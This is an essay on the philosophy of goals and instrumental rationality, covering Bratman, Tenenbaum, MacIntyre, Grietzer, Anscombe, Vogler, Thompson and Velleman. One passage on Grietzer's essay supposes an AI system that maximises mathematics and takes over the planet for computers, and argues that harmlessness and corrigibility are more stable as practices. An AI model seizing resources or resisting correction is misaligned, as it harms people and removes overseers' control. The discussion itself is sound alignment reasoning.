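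Bratman agrees that intentions cannot create reasons in this way. He replies that an intention affects which options a person considers, without adding weight to any of them, because she has to work out how to carry out her plan and rule out whatever would conflict with it. He therefore allows two assessments of what Phil does next. Given his plan to run, hiring a campaign manager makes sense and booking a long cruise in October does not. Apart from the plan, the House is still the better choice, however carefully he campaigns.

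The reply is incomplete, because Phil also has to decide whether to keep the plan. Bratman answers that people have general habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering, and that these habits are reasonable if they serve people well over time. If Phil formed his intention sensibly and his habits are good, he can be rational in carrying it out even when thinking again would have changed his mind. A bold robot in a calm world is in a similar position when it arrives at a hole that has just disappeared. But good habits don't make a decision reasonable if it was unreasonable to begin with, so Phil's envy still counts against him.

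This is persuasive if Phil has not noticed that the House would be better, but less so once he has. If he has already compared 180 with 200, he has done the thinking that his habit was supposed to save, and it is hard to see why the habit should still count in favour of running. In "Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance" (2009), Bratman gave another reason for keeping plans coherent: people need coherent plans to govern their own lives. That may explain why Phil should not intend to run while refusing to raise any money, but he could become just as coherent by giving up the campaign.

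Forming an intention can still change a person's reasons through its effects. Suppose Phil has announced his Senate campaign, and going back to the House would now be worth 30 less to him because donors and voters would trust him less. The House is then worth 170 and the Senate still 180, so he should run for the Senate. An insincere announcement would have had the same effect if people had believed it. This may explain much of what looks like loyalty to an earlier decision, because by the time people think of changing course they have usually signed contracts, learned skills or made promises.

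The case is harder at Phil's break-even point, where his chance of winning is exactly 0.5. If a poll would tell him nothing, both seats are worth 200 and neither choice would be a mistake. Once he has picked the Senate, he seems to have some reason not to drift back and forth, though he would lose nothing by changing his mind once if he had not yet told anyone or spent any money. Bratman can say that a habit of leaving settled questions alone serves Phil well here, since he gains nothing by reopening this one. Tenenbaum doubts that intentions need standards of their own, even in cases like this.

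## Writing a book and doing mathematics: goals that take shape in the work

Tenenbaum thinks actions can play the role Bratman gives to intentions. When someone is in the middle of doing something, that action already guides what she does next. He developed the idea in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), where one of his main examples is writing a book.

Suppose Leila is writing a history of the cinemas in her home town. She has two draft chapters and a publisher who would like the manuscript in about three years. She hasn't decided how long the book will be, whether it will cover the bingo halls that the cinemas became, or how good it must be before she publishes it. Unlike Phil, who began with a short list of options and knew what each was worth to him, Leila can't list her possible books, because most of the differences between them will occur to her only as she writes.

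### Reasoning from one action to another

Tenenbaum compares theories of instrumental rationality by what they treat as the inputs and outputs of practical reasoning:

| Theory | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's, on a common reading | Passions | Acts of will |
| Decision theory | Preferences | Choices |
| Tenenbaum's | Actions in progress | Actions in progress |

By instrumental rationality he means the ability to pursue one's ends coherently and efficiently, whatever they are. He leaves it to another part of philosophy to say which ends are worth having, so he is not an instrumentalist. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, sets out his main principles, which are roughly these:

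- Derivation: someone who is pursuing an end, and knows that certain actions would together be enough to achieve it, reasons from pursuing the end to doing those things. A companion principle covers actions that would merely help.
- Coherence: when she realises that she cannot achieve all her ends together, she gives up at least one of those that conflict.
- Exercise: this reasoning results in an intentional action.

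Leila is writing the book, so she is interviewing a retired projectionist, and so she is catching the bus to his flat. Each step connects one thing she is doing with another. Tenenbaum thinks that coherence follows from derivation, because nobody can take sufficient means to two incompatible ends.

Tenenbaum does not think these principles show people how to resolve a conflict. In his example, a devoted singer takes up marathon running and finds that she cannot hit the right notes while she trains. She could give up either activity, or she could sing a lot and settle for being a decent runner. Richardson would ask which change fits best with her other ends. Tenenbaum thinks instrumental rationality requires only that she change something.

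Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, lists three ways a goal like Leila's is indeterminate. Its content is vague, since "cinema" may or may not include a church hall that showed films on Fridays. Her idea of the book also does not yet rule out everything she would reject, such as a chapter that wrongly made an usher look like a thief. And she has not decided how good the book has to be.

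Leila settles these things as she works. If the projectionist shows her a box of letters from audiences, she may realise that she is writing more about the people who went to the cinema than about the buildings. Unlike Nora, who could choose Sicily before she packed, Leila has to write some of the book to find out what it is.

In *Rational Powers in Action I*, a post on the Brains Blog, Tenenbaum says that people have only indeterminate ends. That is probably too strong. Someone solving a chess problem may not have decided how long to spend on it, but she knows exactly what would count as checkmate. His theory would still matter even if it covered only ends involving books, careers, friendships and dinners.

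### Why he does not start from preferences or intentions

Standard decision theory assumes that a person can rank all her options. Tenenbaum asks whether a life in which he read 3,182 novels and barely did his job would be better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly more work. His ends don't settle this, and he sees no reason why they should. He thinks a theory of instrumental rationality should restrict what people care about as little as possible, so it should allow them to care about reading novels without caring about an exact number.

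Tenenbaum also describes daydreaming on the subway until he reaches his stop. He could have marked a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. If an ideally rational person makes the best choice at every moment, he repeatedly fell short. But he was on the train to get to work, and he got there. Defenders of decision theory can say that people with limited minds do well to ignore such options. Tenenbaum replies that his trip was perfectly rational, not just good for someone with a limited mind.

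A rational choice can also lead to an irrational action. Mary prefers an apple to a pear and chooses the apple, but she climbs an electric fence to get it and predictably loses her sense of taste. Tenenbaum thinks a theory of practical rationality should assess how she gets the apple as well as which fruit she chooses.

Tenenbaum avoids a separate category of intentions by pointing out that most actions have gaps. A man baking a cake turns on the oven, checks on the cat, then whips the eggs. Checking on the cat does nothing for the cake, but he is still baking, and he will tell a friend that he can't help her move house today. For Tenenbaum, a plan for next summer is an action whose gap comes at the beginning. Ruling out conflicting options, which Bratman considers characteristic of intentions, is then a feature of any action that takes time.

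### A thousand mornings

Suppose Leila has about a thousand days to write a book, and an acceptable one would take about three hundred days of work. On most mornings she would rather swim than write, and she correctly thinks that one day won't affect whether she finishes. But if she swims whenever she prefers to, she will never finish the book, and she would rather have written on any of those mornings than end up without one. Since the book's length, the standard it must meet and her deadline are all inexact, there seems to be no morning by which she must start.

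Tenenbaum concludes that rationality must permit Leila to write when she would prefer to swim, or she could never rationally finish the book. He also concludes that it must require her to use this permission often enough, though not on any particular day. She can therefore act rationally on each of the thousand days and still act irrationally over the three years.

He supports this with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A scientist offers a woman $100,000 to wear a device that gives her a constant electric shock, at first too weak to feel. She can then raise the current one setting at a time, earning another $100,000 for each increase, but she can never lower it. She can barely tell neighbouring settings apart, if at all, so each increase seems worth the money. But at the highest settings she would be in agony and would gladly return all the money to be rid of the device.

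Call the settings *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on up to *s*₁₀₀₀, where the number of settings is invented. She prefers *s*₁ to *s*₀, *s*₂ to *s*₁, and each later setting to the one before it, but she also prefers *s*₀ to *s*₁₀₀₀. A utility function *u* for these preferences would need

*u*(*s*₀) < *u*(*s*₁) < … < *u*(*s*₁₀₀₀) < *u*(*s*₀),

which is impossible, because no number is less than itself. Her preferences break the rule of transitivity, and whichever setting she chooses, there is another that she prefers.

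A decision theorist may say that her preferences are therefore mistaken. A thousand steps cannot add up to agony unless some of them make her worse off, even if she does not notice, so there must be a last setting at which it is rational to stop. Tenenbaum answers by imagining a man whose back pain is already as bad as the woman's pain would be at that setting. A company offers him $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise his pain by one unnoticeable step, and he wants the money for a new kitchen. It seems harsh to call him irrational for accepting, but if the money does not justify the step for the woman, it should not justify it for him, provided that they are equally rich and have the same preferences.

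This is a strong argument that the woman's mistake does not lie in any single step taken by itself, but a weaker one that no best setting exists. Tenenbaum allows, in a footnote about the cake, that there might be an exact last moment to stop listening to the radio, though he has no way of knowing it. A best setting of that kind would make little difference to the woman, because she still could not find it.

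She has to change her goals before she can stop sensibly. If she began by wanting as much money as possible and no pain at all, the device makes these goals incompatible. She might settle for a significant amount of money and only a little pain, and then many settings would be acceptable. These less demanding goals are outputs of her encounter with the device. Tenenbaum's principles explain why she needed to revise the old ones, but would also have allowed her to refuse the money.

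### Writing often enough

In a symposium on the book in Philosophical Inquiries (2023), Erasmus Mayr objects that "often enough" is poor guidance. If someone takes *War and Peace* to the beach and knows only that he must read it often enough, he still doesn't know whether to read or swim now. Tenenbaum replies that nothing more exact would be correct. A nervous skydiver at the plane's door has to jump soon enough, but there is no instant at which reason requires her to bend her knees to jump.

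People who don't trust themselves to work toward a goal often enough can adopt what Tenenbaum calls intermediate policies. Leila might commit to writing 2,000 words a week. She adopts this new, more definite goal because the original one doesn't determine what she should do on a given day. A stricter policy makes it harder to drift, but it may also stop her from taking a day off when she has good reason to, such as on the first warm day of March.

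Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, accepts much of this but doubts that Leila acts rationally every morning. A person can be making a cake at two o'clock even if the kitchen burns down at five past. Similarly, Leila may be frittering away her three years while she swims, and if so she is already acting irrationally that morning, though the swim alone is harmless. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replies that frittering away one's life is more like killing someone than like crossing a street. If a man survives, nobody was killing him, and if Leila reforms and finishes the book, she was not frittering away the years. Ordinary speech seems to favour Andreou, since we tell people that they are frittering away their savings while they still have time to stop. But her point is compatible with most of Tenenbaum's view, because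 what is wrong with the morning still depends on the longer pattern.

Andreou also objects to settling for "good enough". If the self-torturer would find it satisfactory to stop at setting 0 but great to stop at setting 20, stopping at 0 seems rash. Andreou proposes that when every option has a preferred alternative, a rational person should choose one that falls clearly in the best category available, whether that is "great" or only "bad". Tenenbaum agrees that people can sort meals or cars into such categories, because having a good meal is a single end with its own standards. He doubts that there is always a further standard for combinations of money and pain. If he is right, the woman has to decide how much of each is enough for her, and her earlier goals may not have settled it.

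### When the book may fail

Leila doesn't know that her book will be any good, or even that she will finish it. Tenenbaum's principle of derivation applies to people who know of sufficient means to their ends. When they don't, he says, they are doing something different: Leila is only *trying* to write a good book.

Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, sees no reason why uncertainty should change a person's end. Staying out all night before a marathon may be compatible with trying to finish it, but a serious runner will go to bed, because staying out is incompatible with finishing. The runner judges herself by whether she finishes, so if she collapses after thirty kilometres she will think she has failed, however hard she tried.

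Tenenbaum answers that no simple principle covers both kinds of case. "Take the means most likely to achieve your end" is too strict, because the likeliest means may ruin everything else a person cares about. "Do something that might achieve it" is too lax, because a man who wants a house could satisfy it by chatting to a millionaire who might buy him one. He also thinks trying has its own standards. If Leila is really trying to write a good book, she will, other things being equal, prefer a method more likely to produce one. This is a good case for an additional principle, but it does not show that her goal is different, since the success she hopes for is the book's.

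Brunero presses the same point with Patty, who chairs a philosophy department and wants permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on principle and lobbies a committee instead, without knowing whether that will succeed. She seems rational, although she rejects the only means she knows to be sufficient. Tenenbaum can say that her end is only to try to get permission, and that lobbying is enough for that. Brunero then changes the story so that Patty only has to collect a form from the mathematics building to get permission, but she has an intense phobia of the place and lobbies the committee instead. If being unwilling to take a sufficient means can change Patty's end from getting permission to trying to get it, then the phobic Patty is not irrational either. Tenenbaum accepts this result if her fear has given her the goal of avoiding the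 building. If she thinks she ought to go and fails to, he admits that he still has misgivings about how his theory should treat weakness of will.

Another of Brunero's cases concerns the start of a project. A woman decides to swim in tomorrow's race and knows she has to register, but she neither registers nor does anything else about it. She looks irrational, but she has no action in progress that she could be pursuing badly. Tenenbaum says that if she has even turned down a party because of the race, she has begun. If she has done nothing, he suggests that the incoherence may lie in her beliefs about the future. Brunero would instead count intentions as inputs alongside actions. That seems sensible, and it requires Tenenbaum to give up only the claim that actions are the sole starting point.

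### Lowering the standard

If Leila decides what her book is as she writes it, she could guarantee success by asking less and less of herself. The history could become a pamphlet, then a blog post, then a box of notes for a future historian. She would never have a goal and fail to take the means to it.

Paul thinks such cases involve a failure of instrumental rationality, because dropping a standard whenever it becomes inconvenient is not an effective way to achieve one's ends. Tenenbaum discusses a similar character, who sets out to find the Holy Grail, hears about a murderous rabbit and goes home saying that nobody needs the Grail. She breaks none of his principles, because she gives up the end along with the means. He says she still falls short of ideal rationality, because cowardice limits the ends she can pursue. He compares this with his own odd way of holding a pen, which prevents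 him from using fountain pens. He never writes badly as long as he avoids them, but his ability to write is still limited.

Paul anticipates this objection and replies that such a limit can be useful, for instance if cowardice keeps a weak-willed man from robbing a bank. Tenenbaum grants that one defect can make up for another but insists that it is still a defect. This seems right about the coward, but it does not help Leila much, because an author who cuts three chapters may be losing her nerve or may have discovered that the book is better without them. The difference lies in her reasons, and to tell which she had, we would have to ask whether the shorter book is any good. Tenenbaum deliberately leaves such questions out of his theory.

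Haase raises the related difficulty that if reasoning both begins and ends with actions in progress, the completed book seems to fall outside it. Tenenbaum tentatively answers that such an action is complete only when the agent recognises that it is. If someone filling a guest's bowl with soup doesn't notice that it is full, they keep pouring and the soup spills onto the table. Similarly, Leila has to judge at some point that what she has written is the book she was aiming to write, and in doing so she settles whatever was still undecided about her aim.

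### Learning chess for sweets

Leila can decide for herself much of what her book should be, but a mathematician choosing a problem relies more on standards that other mathematicians have developed. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives the best-known account of activities with shared standards like these, which he calls practices. A practice is a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people achieve goods that belong to the activity, and their abilities and their idea of what is worth achieving grow. MacIntyre counts chess, farming and architecture as practices, but not noughts and crosses, planting turnips or bricklaying.

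MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but wants sweets. An adult offers the child sweets for playing once a week, and more for winning, and always plays so that winning is difficult but possible, so the child plays to win. A child who cares only about the sweets has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. The adult hopes that in time the child will come to care about the analytical skill, imagination and competitive intensity that chess demands, because a child who cares about these would defeat only himself or herself by cheating.

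The sweets are an external good, which the child could get in other ways. The goods of playing well are internal to chess, because people can achieve them only by playing chess or something like it, and can recognise them only through experience of playing. Callard's music student also relied on chocolate, but she was already trying to love music, whereas this child is not trying to love chess and may acquire the new goal without deliberating about whether to have it. The standards of good play existed long before the child began to play.

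### Tao on good mathematics

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (2026), in The Gradient, uses a similar idea of a practice to argue that rational people have no final goals. Its main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's "What is good mathematics?" (2007), which lists many qualities of good mathematics, such as solving a hard problem, explaining something clearly or building a useful theory. Tao adds that the best work also belongs to a larger story and leads to further good mathematics of many kinds.

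Tao's own illustration is Szemerédi's theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any collection of whole numbers that is not too sparse contains evenly spaced sequences of any length. Mathematicians have proved it in several very different ways. The prime numbers are too sparse for the theorem to apply directly, but ideas from those proofs helped Ben Green and Tao show that the primes contain such sequences too (5, 11, 17, 23, 29 is a short one).

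Grietzer finds it artificial to divide Tao's account into a list of valuable results and a theory about what causes more of them. On that division, a mathematician's goal would be to maximise the results, and a feeling that some work was "on to something" would be a clue about means. But if the value of mathematics lay only in what the work leads to, that value would be hard to locate, since the work mostly leads to more mathematics. Nor can the value lie only in acting rationally, because mathematicians want to prove things and are not performing a ritual. Grietzer concludes that they aim to take part excellently in an open-ended process, promoting mathematics mathematically. The general pattern, which Grietzer sums up as "promote x x-ingly", also covers an honest person who promotes honesty honestly.

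This changes how people should reflect on their values. Suppose we find that freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable. Grietzer takes this connection as evidence that freedom is a real value, part of a whole whose elements support one another, whereas someone looking for a short list of final goals may infer that freedom matters only as a means. Grietzer's reading fits how people defend quantum physics by mentioning its applications without meaning that only the applications matter. But mutual support cannot be enough to make work good, because skilful fraud can also fund and inspire more skilful fraud. Grietzer does not offer mutual support as a full definition of good work, and treats moral virtues such as kindness as practices that apply everywhere, so a swindler would fail by the standards of those virtues.

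### A rule for choosing the next problem

Grietzer describes an agent of this kind as seeking high scores overall, but specifically by means of high-scoring actions. In a simple version of the rule, an act's own excellence counts for up to 10 points, and the future excellence it promotes counts for up to 3. A mathematician might score three projects like this, with invented numbers:

| Project | Own excellence | Future excellence | Total |
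|---|---|---|---|
| A good proof that opens up a new area | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| A beautiful proof that leads to little else | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| A sloppy, overhyped paper that attracts money to the field | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Future effects settle the choice between the two good proofs, but they cannot justify writing the sloppy paper. In general, no act can rank above another whose own excellence is more than 3 points higher. Suppose the money would pay for ten young mathematicians whose work would be worth 400 points in all. Someone who simply added up excellence would write the sloppy paper, but under the rule those 400 points count as only 3.

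The essay extends this to AI. An AI system with the goal of producing as much mathematics as possible might try to take over the planet for its computers. Seizing computers is not good mathematics, so a system that followed the rule would have little reason to do it. Grietzer says the issue is nuanced because it depends on where the boundaries of a practice lie. The essay also argues that harmlessness and willingness to accept correction would be more stable as practices than as goals or rules. This all depends on the system scoring its actions correctly, since the limit of 3 points gives no protection if the system scores a terrible action 9.

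The rule undervalues dull but necessary work. Filling in a grant application might score 1 + 3, less than any decent afternoon of mathematics, but if mathematicians always chose the higher score, their department would eventually close. Grietzer proposes separate support practices for getting resources, with their own standards, so that a well-made application could score highly as an application. The mathematician would still have to divide her week between the two kinds of practice, and neither set of scores would determine how. Perhaps she can only follow Tenenbaum's advice to Leila and apply for grants often enough.

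### Whether the mathematician has a goal

We can test whether the mathematician wants there to be as much excellent mathematics as possible. Suppose she could spend one year on hack work that scores 2 for excellence and then nine years on work that scores 9 a year, for a total of 83. Or she could do steady work that scores 6 a year for ten years, for a total of 60. She chooses by adding the first year's score to a score for what that year's work does for the future. The hack work gets 2 + 3 = 5, and the steady work, if it does nothing extra for the future, gets 6 + 0 = 6. She therefore chooses the steady work and ends up with less excellence overall, so maximizing the total was not her goal.

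The mathematician still has a goal, because she acts for the sake of doing mathematics well, and at least partly for its own sake. Schmidtz's runner who just wants to be out running also has a final goal, although there is no finishing line. A utility function that fits the mathematician's choices would be poor evidence that she has a goal. What she turns down, such as a sloppy paper or a year of hack work, is better evidence because her goal explains why she refuses it.

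Grietzer could reply that the mathematician cannot say what doing mathematics well amounts to without relying on the practice itself. That is true, but Leila could not have described her finished book either, and she was certainly trying to write one. It seems better to say that the mathematician has an unusual kind of goal. It concerns how she works now as well as what her work brings about, and its content comes from standards that she and her colleagues keep changing. In 1936, Paul Erdős and Pál Turán proposed a conjecture that Szemerédi later proved. They could not have been aiming at the methods that mathematicians have since invented for it, but those methods are a large part of why it now looks like such a good problem.

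## The man at the pump: how general a goal must be to explain an action

A mathematician asked why she is covering a page with symbols could say that she is simplifying an expression, checking a lemma or trying to prove a conjecture, and all three answers could be true. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe explained how such descriptions are related. In her main example, a man is pumping water into a house's water tank. Someone else has contaminated the source with a poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The leaders of a murderous government live there with their families. The poisoner has explained all this to the man at the pump, and hopes that better people will take power once the leaders are dead.

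If we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down, he can say that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the tank, and he is filling the tank to poison the people in the house. Each answer describes the same action with more of its circumstances, and each thing he does is a means to the next. Anscombe thinks we can speak of four intentions or of only one, the last, because it includes the others.

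Other things are also true of what he is doing. His arm throws a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. If we ask why he is beating out that rhythm, he may say that he hadn't noticed it, just as Davidson's man did not know that he was alerting a prowler. We then have no reason to keep asking why, because he is not doing it intentionally.

The series of answers can change while the movements stay the same. Anscombe imagines that the man knows about the poison but doesn't care about it, because he is doing his usual job and only wants his pay. The tank fills and the people die just as before. She says he fills the tank intentionally but, despite knowing about the poison, does not intentionally poison anyone. An observer could therefore know everything the man does, and everything he expects to result from it, without knowing his goal.

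A test of Anscombe's would help the observer. If a person does one thing in order to bring about another, he can't keep that intention while accepting that the first won't lead to the second. Suppose someone tells the man that the families left for good last night. If he was pumping to poison them, he has to stop, disbelieve the news or find another reason to pump, but he can carry on if he was pumping for his pay.

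### Where the questions stop

The series of intentional actions has a lower end. The man's muscles contract when he moves his arm, but he normally cannot say how he contracts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* explains that Anscombe does not count this as a further intentional action within the series. A patient learning to tense one muscle after an injury would be different, since she could say what she was tensing and why.

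Anscombe finds a break near the upper end, between poisoning the leaders and changing the government. The man is already poisoning them, but it would be odd to say he is already putting good people in power. He is pumping *in order to* do that. She thinks that the less we can take success for granted, the more we need those words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells the case without this break and treats the change of government as the widest description of what he is doing. The difference matters little for explaining why he pumps, because a new government can be his goal whether or not we say he is already installing one.

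As with Hume's questions about exercise, the order of the answers need not be the order in which the man acquired his goals. He may have decided last week to kill the leaders and then looked for a way to do it. Or he may have been pumping for ten minutes just to fill the tank when the poisoner told him the plan, in which case he acquired a new goal without starting a new movement.

### A saucer of mud

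We could then ask the man why he wants a new government, and he might say that people would have a good life under it. This answer shows what he thinks is good about what he is doing at the pump, rather than describing anything more that he is doing there. Anscombe calls such an answer a desirability characterisation, and thinks that the "why?" questions have to end in one.

Anscombe asks us to imagine someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he replies that he just wants it. We would try to find out what appeals to him about it, perhaps the smell, or having something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion and says that anything can be an object of desire, he is talking what she calls "fair nonsense".

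*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes the principle behind the example, that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong about whether the thing has the good feature he sees in it, but that feature must really be a form of good. A man who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his eczema meets the condition even if it won't, because health is good. If he wants it because today is Tuesday, he doesn't meet the condition unless he can say what is good about having mud on a Tuesday.

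The condition is easier to meet than it may sound, because Anscombe thinks there are many forms of good and does not require anyone to act for a grand end like the one some readers find in Aristotle. She even thinks we can understand Milton's Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good". If we ask him what is good about that, he can answer that he keeps his freedom by refusing to submit.

These last answers are often very general. "Because it's pleasant" fits almost as many actions as "to be happy", and by itself it would not explain why someone is crouching beside a river. It explains more at the end of a series of answers. The man is crouching to scoop up mud, which explains why he is at the river, and he wants the mud because he finds the smell pleasant.

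In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling examines Anscombe's claim that the right kind of final answer makes any further question pointless or impossible. "It's pleasant" usually ends the conversation. But the man in Hume's example could say why he wanted health, and someone who put off a hospital appointment to smell mud could be asked why that pleasure mattered so much. It may be enough for Anscombe that the final answer makes the action intelligible, even if people can still ask whether it was worth doing.

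### Chopping nuts for a salad

Candace Vogler follows Anscombe in using "Why?" questions but thinks an action can be rational without a desirability characterisation. In *Reasonably Vicious* (2002), she argues that a reason shows how a step fits into an action that has a stopping point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a cook making a salad, who chops hazelnuts, slices three persimmons, adds watercress and dressing, and is then finished. Chopping the nuts is rational because it gets her closer to the finished salad, and it would not be rational to go on chopping them after the salad was made.

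An earlier version of *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* adds that there are two kinds of such reasons. Buying watercress is a means to making the salad, while chopping the nuts is part of making it. Vogler calls both kinds calculative, and thinks that people who have a reason to act always or almost always have a calculative one. They may also act for pleasure or from principle, but they don't have to. A person can tie her shoes without any view of what makes a life good. Vogler infers that someone can be thoroughly immoral without being irrational.

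On this account, the man with the saucer has good reasons for what he does. He walks to the river to reach the mud, bends down to scoop it up and stops when the saucer is full. Yet he would still baffle us. Vogler and Anscombe seem to be answering different questions. A passer-by who wonders why he is bending down learns why when he says "I'm collecting mud", but his wife already knows that and wants to know why anyone would collect mud.

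For Vogler, an end is where an action stops, and her theory is not about the thinking that led to the action. The cook could have planned the salad for days, or she could have started chopping nuts for a cake, found she had no eggs, and put the nuts in a salad instead. In the second case, the chopping turned out to be part of making a salad, but her reason for it at the time was the cake. So the structure of a finished action does not always show which goal the person had at each step.

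Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), opposes the belief-desire model more directly. A cook who is asked why she is chopping nuts may say "I'm making a salad". Thompson calls this a naive rationalisation because it explains one action by a larger action under way, without mentioning a state of mind. "I want to make a salad" is a sophisticated rationalisation because it cites a desire. Davidson would take the desire to be the real explanation, but Thompson thinks the naive version is more basic.

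Thompson imagines people who have only naive explanations. Their cook is slicing persimmons and will trim the watercress in a minute. If she can talk only about what she is doing, she has to say both that she is trimming the watercress, because that is part of making the salad, and that she isn't, because she is still slicing persimmons. To avoid the confusion, these people start saying "I'm going to trim the watercress". They say "I intend to" about things they have only planned, and "I want to" about things they may not have planned. Thompson concludes that "want" and "intend" show how far an action has got and do not name mental states that cause it.

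If he is right, the cook doesn't need a separate desire for a salad before she starts making one. When she says at noon that she wants to make a salad tonight, she is saying that she is at a very early stage of making it. This resembles Tenenbaum's view that someone with plans for next summer is already acting on them.

But a phrase that shows how far someone has got in an action can also refer to something real. "I've bought the ticket" places a traveller at an early stage of her journey, and it also refers to an actual ticket. It also seems possible to want to do something without being at any stage of doing it. A man on a diet can want to make a chocolate cake for months, and resist each time, without being at all engaged in making one.

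Failing actions raise a further difficulty. Suppose that, unknown to the man, the pipe from the pump has a large hole in it and no water reaches the house. "I'm pumping because I'm filling the tank" now looks false, while "I'm pumping because I want to fill the tank" is still true. Thompson can point out that a cook who dropped the bowl was making a salad even though no salad resulted. This works better for the cook, who had got halfway, than for the man, whose pumping never put any water in the tank. He was at least *trying* to fill it, and trying is something people do. But it is hard to say what makes his pumping an attempt to fill the tank without mentioning an aim that he has even though no water is getting there.

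### An aim that every action shares

David Velleman thinks people aim to make sense to themselves in everything they do. His *Practical Reflection* (1989) opens with someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly cannot remember why. He knows where he is and that he is walking, but he stops until he can work out what he was up to. Velleman takes the stop as a sign that the walker wanted all along to understand what he was doing.

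Velleman also has an argument about what makes an action a person's own. Someone who was rude at a party may disown the rudeness by blaming the drink. Frankfurt once suggested that a desire is fully a person's own if she also wants it to move her. Gary Watson replied that we can ask whether this second desire is her own, and ask the same about her values. Velleman's solution is the desire to act for reasons, which she could not disown without ceasing to be an agent. Because he also wants to explain what reasons are, he cannot use the word to describe this desire, so he describes it, roughly, as a desire to understand what one is doing. Watson was not persuaded that a motive someone cannot disown is what the argument needs.

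If every action has this aim, it is hard to see how the aim could explain any one of them. People who went out last night and people who stayed at home all had it. Velleman answers that the aim works together with more particular motives. Suppose the walker wants to buy a coat from a shop further up Fifth Avenue. This desire gives him a reason to go there and lets him understand why he is going. His wish to make sense to himself then joins his wish for the coat in motivating him to go.

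The added weight can change what someone does when one option gains more of it than the other. Suppose Omar is at a party and cannot decide whether to go home or stay and wash up. His wish to go home has a strength of, say, 6, and his wish to help has a strength of 5. If both options made equal sense to him and each gained 2 points, he would still go home, by 8 to 7. But he has told the host that he is staying and has rolled up his sleeves, so he would be puzzled to find himself walking out. If only staying gains the 2 points, he stays, by 7 to 6.

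A goal that all actions share can therefore help explain a choice if the options serve it to different degrees. Nora's wish to be happy could help explain why she turned down a job she expected to make her miserable, though it does not explain why she bought fish.

Velleman's aim is an input to all deliberation, and nobody arrives at it by deliberating. In later work he treats it less as one desire among others and more as a drive built into how people think. Its role is then like that of Phil's rule for choosing under uncertainty, and it is less clear that we should call it a goal.

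Many of Velleman's readers doubt that people have the aim at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that this is partly because philosophers spend much of their time lecturing to students who show little wish to understand anything. Velleman cites research on cognitive dissonance as evidence for the aim, but people in those experiments usually don't know that they are adjusting their attitudes, and are disturbed to find out.

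A rival theory raises another doubt. Paul Katsafanas, drawing on Nietzsche, argues that every action aims at meeting and overcoming resistance, so people always have some reason to prefer the more challenging of two attainable goals. Someone doing a hard crossword fits both his theory and Velleman's, since she understands what she is doing and is overcoming resistance. It is therefore weak evidence for an aim this general that people's actions fit it. We would learn more from someone who could easily explain why she takes the lift but has no idea why she would take the stairs, because Velleman's aim favours the lift and Katsafanas's favours the stairs.

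### Wanting to do exactly that

The man at the pump could also say that he wants to move his arm in exactly this way, at this speed and at this moment. If he makes up this answer by watching his own arm, it will match whatever he does without explaining any of it. Anscombe's test also can't be applied, because there is no further result that the movement could fail to bring about.

"I just wanted to" is sometimes informative all the same. If a woman is tapping on a café table and her friend thinks it is a signal, he learns from this answer that it isn't. Anscombe accepts that people do some things for no particular reason, but she doesn't think they can say so about everything. If someone gathered all the green books in his house, spread them carefully on the roof and said he had no particular reason, we would think he was joking or hiding something. Tapping takes no effort or planning, whereas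 the books had to be found and carried up a ladder.

A very detailed goal can explain an action. A gymnast may want to land with her feet together, her knees bent at a certain angle and her arms level. She has this landing in mind before she jumps, and she can fall short of it. If she climbs back onto the beam after a landing that looked perfect to everyone else, her goal explains why. A detailed goal is a poor explanation only when someone copies its details from the action afterwards, because then the action could not have fallen short of it.

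### Coffee in an awkward cup

Psychologists have studied which description of an action the person doing it has in mind. Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner set out the best-known account, action identification theory, in "What Do People Think They're Doing?" (1987). In their terms, one description of an action is higher than another if people do the first by doing the second. Poisoning the leaders is therefore higher than pumping, which is higher than moving an arm.

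According to the theory, people guide an action by whichever description of it is foremost in their minds. They tend to move to a higher description when they can and to a lower one when the action becomes difficult. A practised cook thinks she is making dinner, while a beginner thinks he is boiling water and looking for the kettle.

In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) made drinking coffee difficult for some students. In a preliminary study, they gave 32 students coffee in either ordinary cups or cups fixed on top of tin cans full of rocks, which stood about 20 centimetres high and weighed half a kilogram. The students then rated how well 30 descriptions fitted what they were doing. On average, low-level descriptions such as "swallowing" made up 0.55 of a student's total rating with the awkward cups and 0.43 with the ordinary ones. Effects of coffee such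 as "getting nervous" made up 0.07 with the awkward cups and 0.13 with the ordinary ones.

The main experiment tested whether people who are thinking about details are more open to a new description of what they are doing. Another 40 students, all daily coffee drinkers, drank decaffeinated coffee from one kind of cup or the other. They then filled in a questionnaire with leading statements. For 18 of them, it suggested that coffee makes people seek stimulation, and for the other 22, that it makes people avoid it. Finally, they listened to music on headphones and could adjust the volume. The average settings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

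| Suggestion about coffee | Ordinary cup | Awkward cup |
|---|---|---|
| It makes people seek stimulation | 4.22 | 5.47 |
| It makes people avoid stimulation | 5.20 | 4.03 |

Students with awkward cups followed the suggestion, and the difference between their two averages was statistically reliable. Those with ordinary cups went slightly the other way, but that difference was not reliable.

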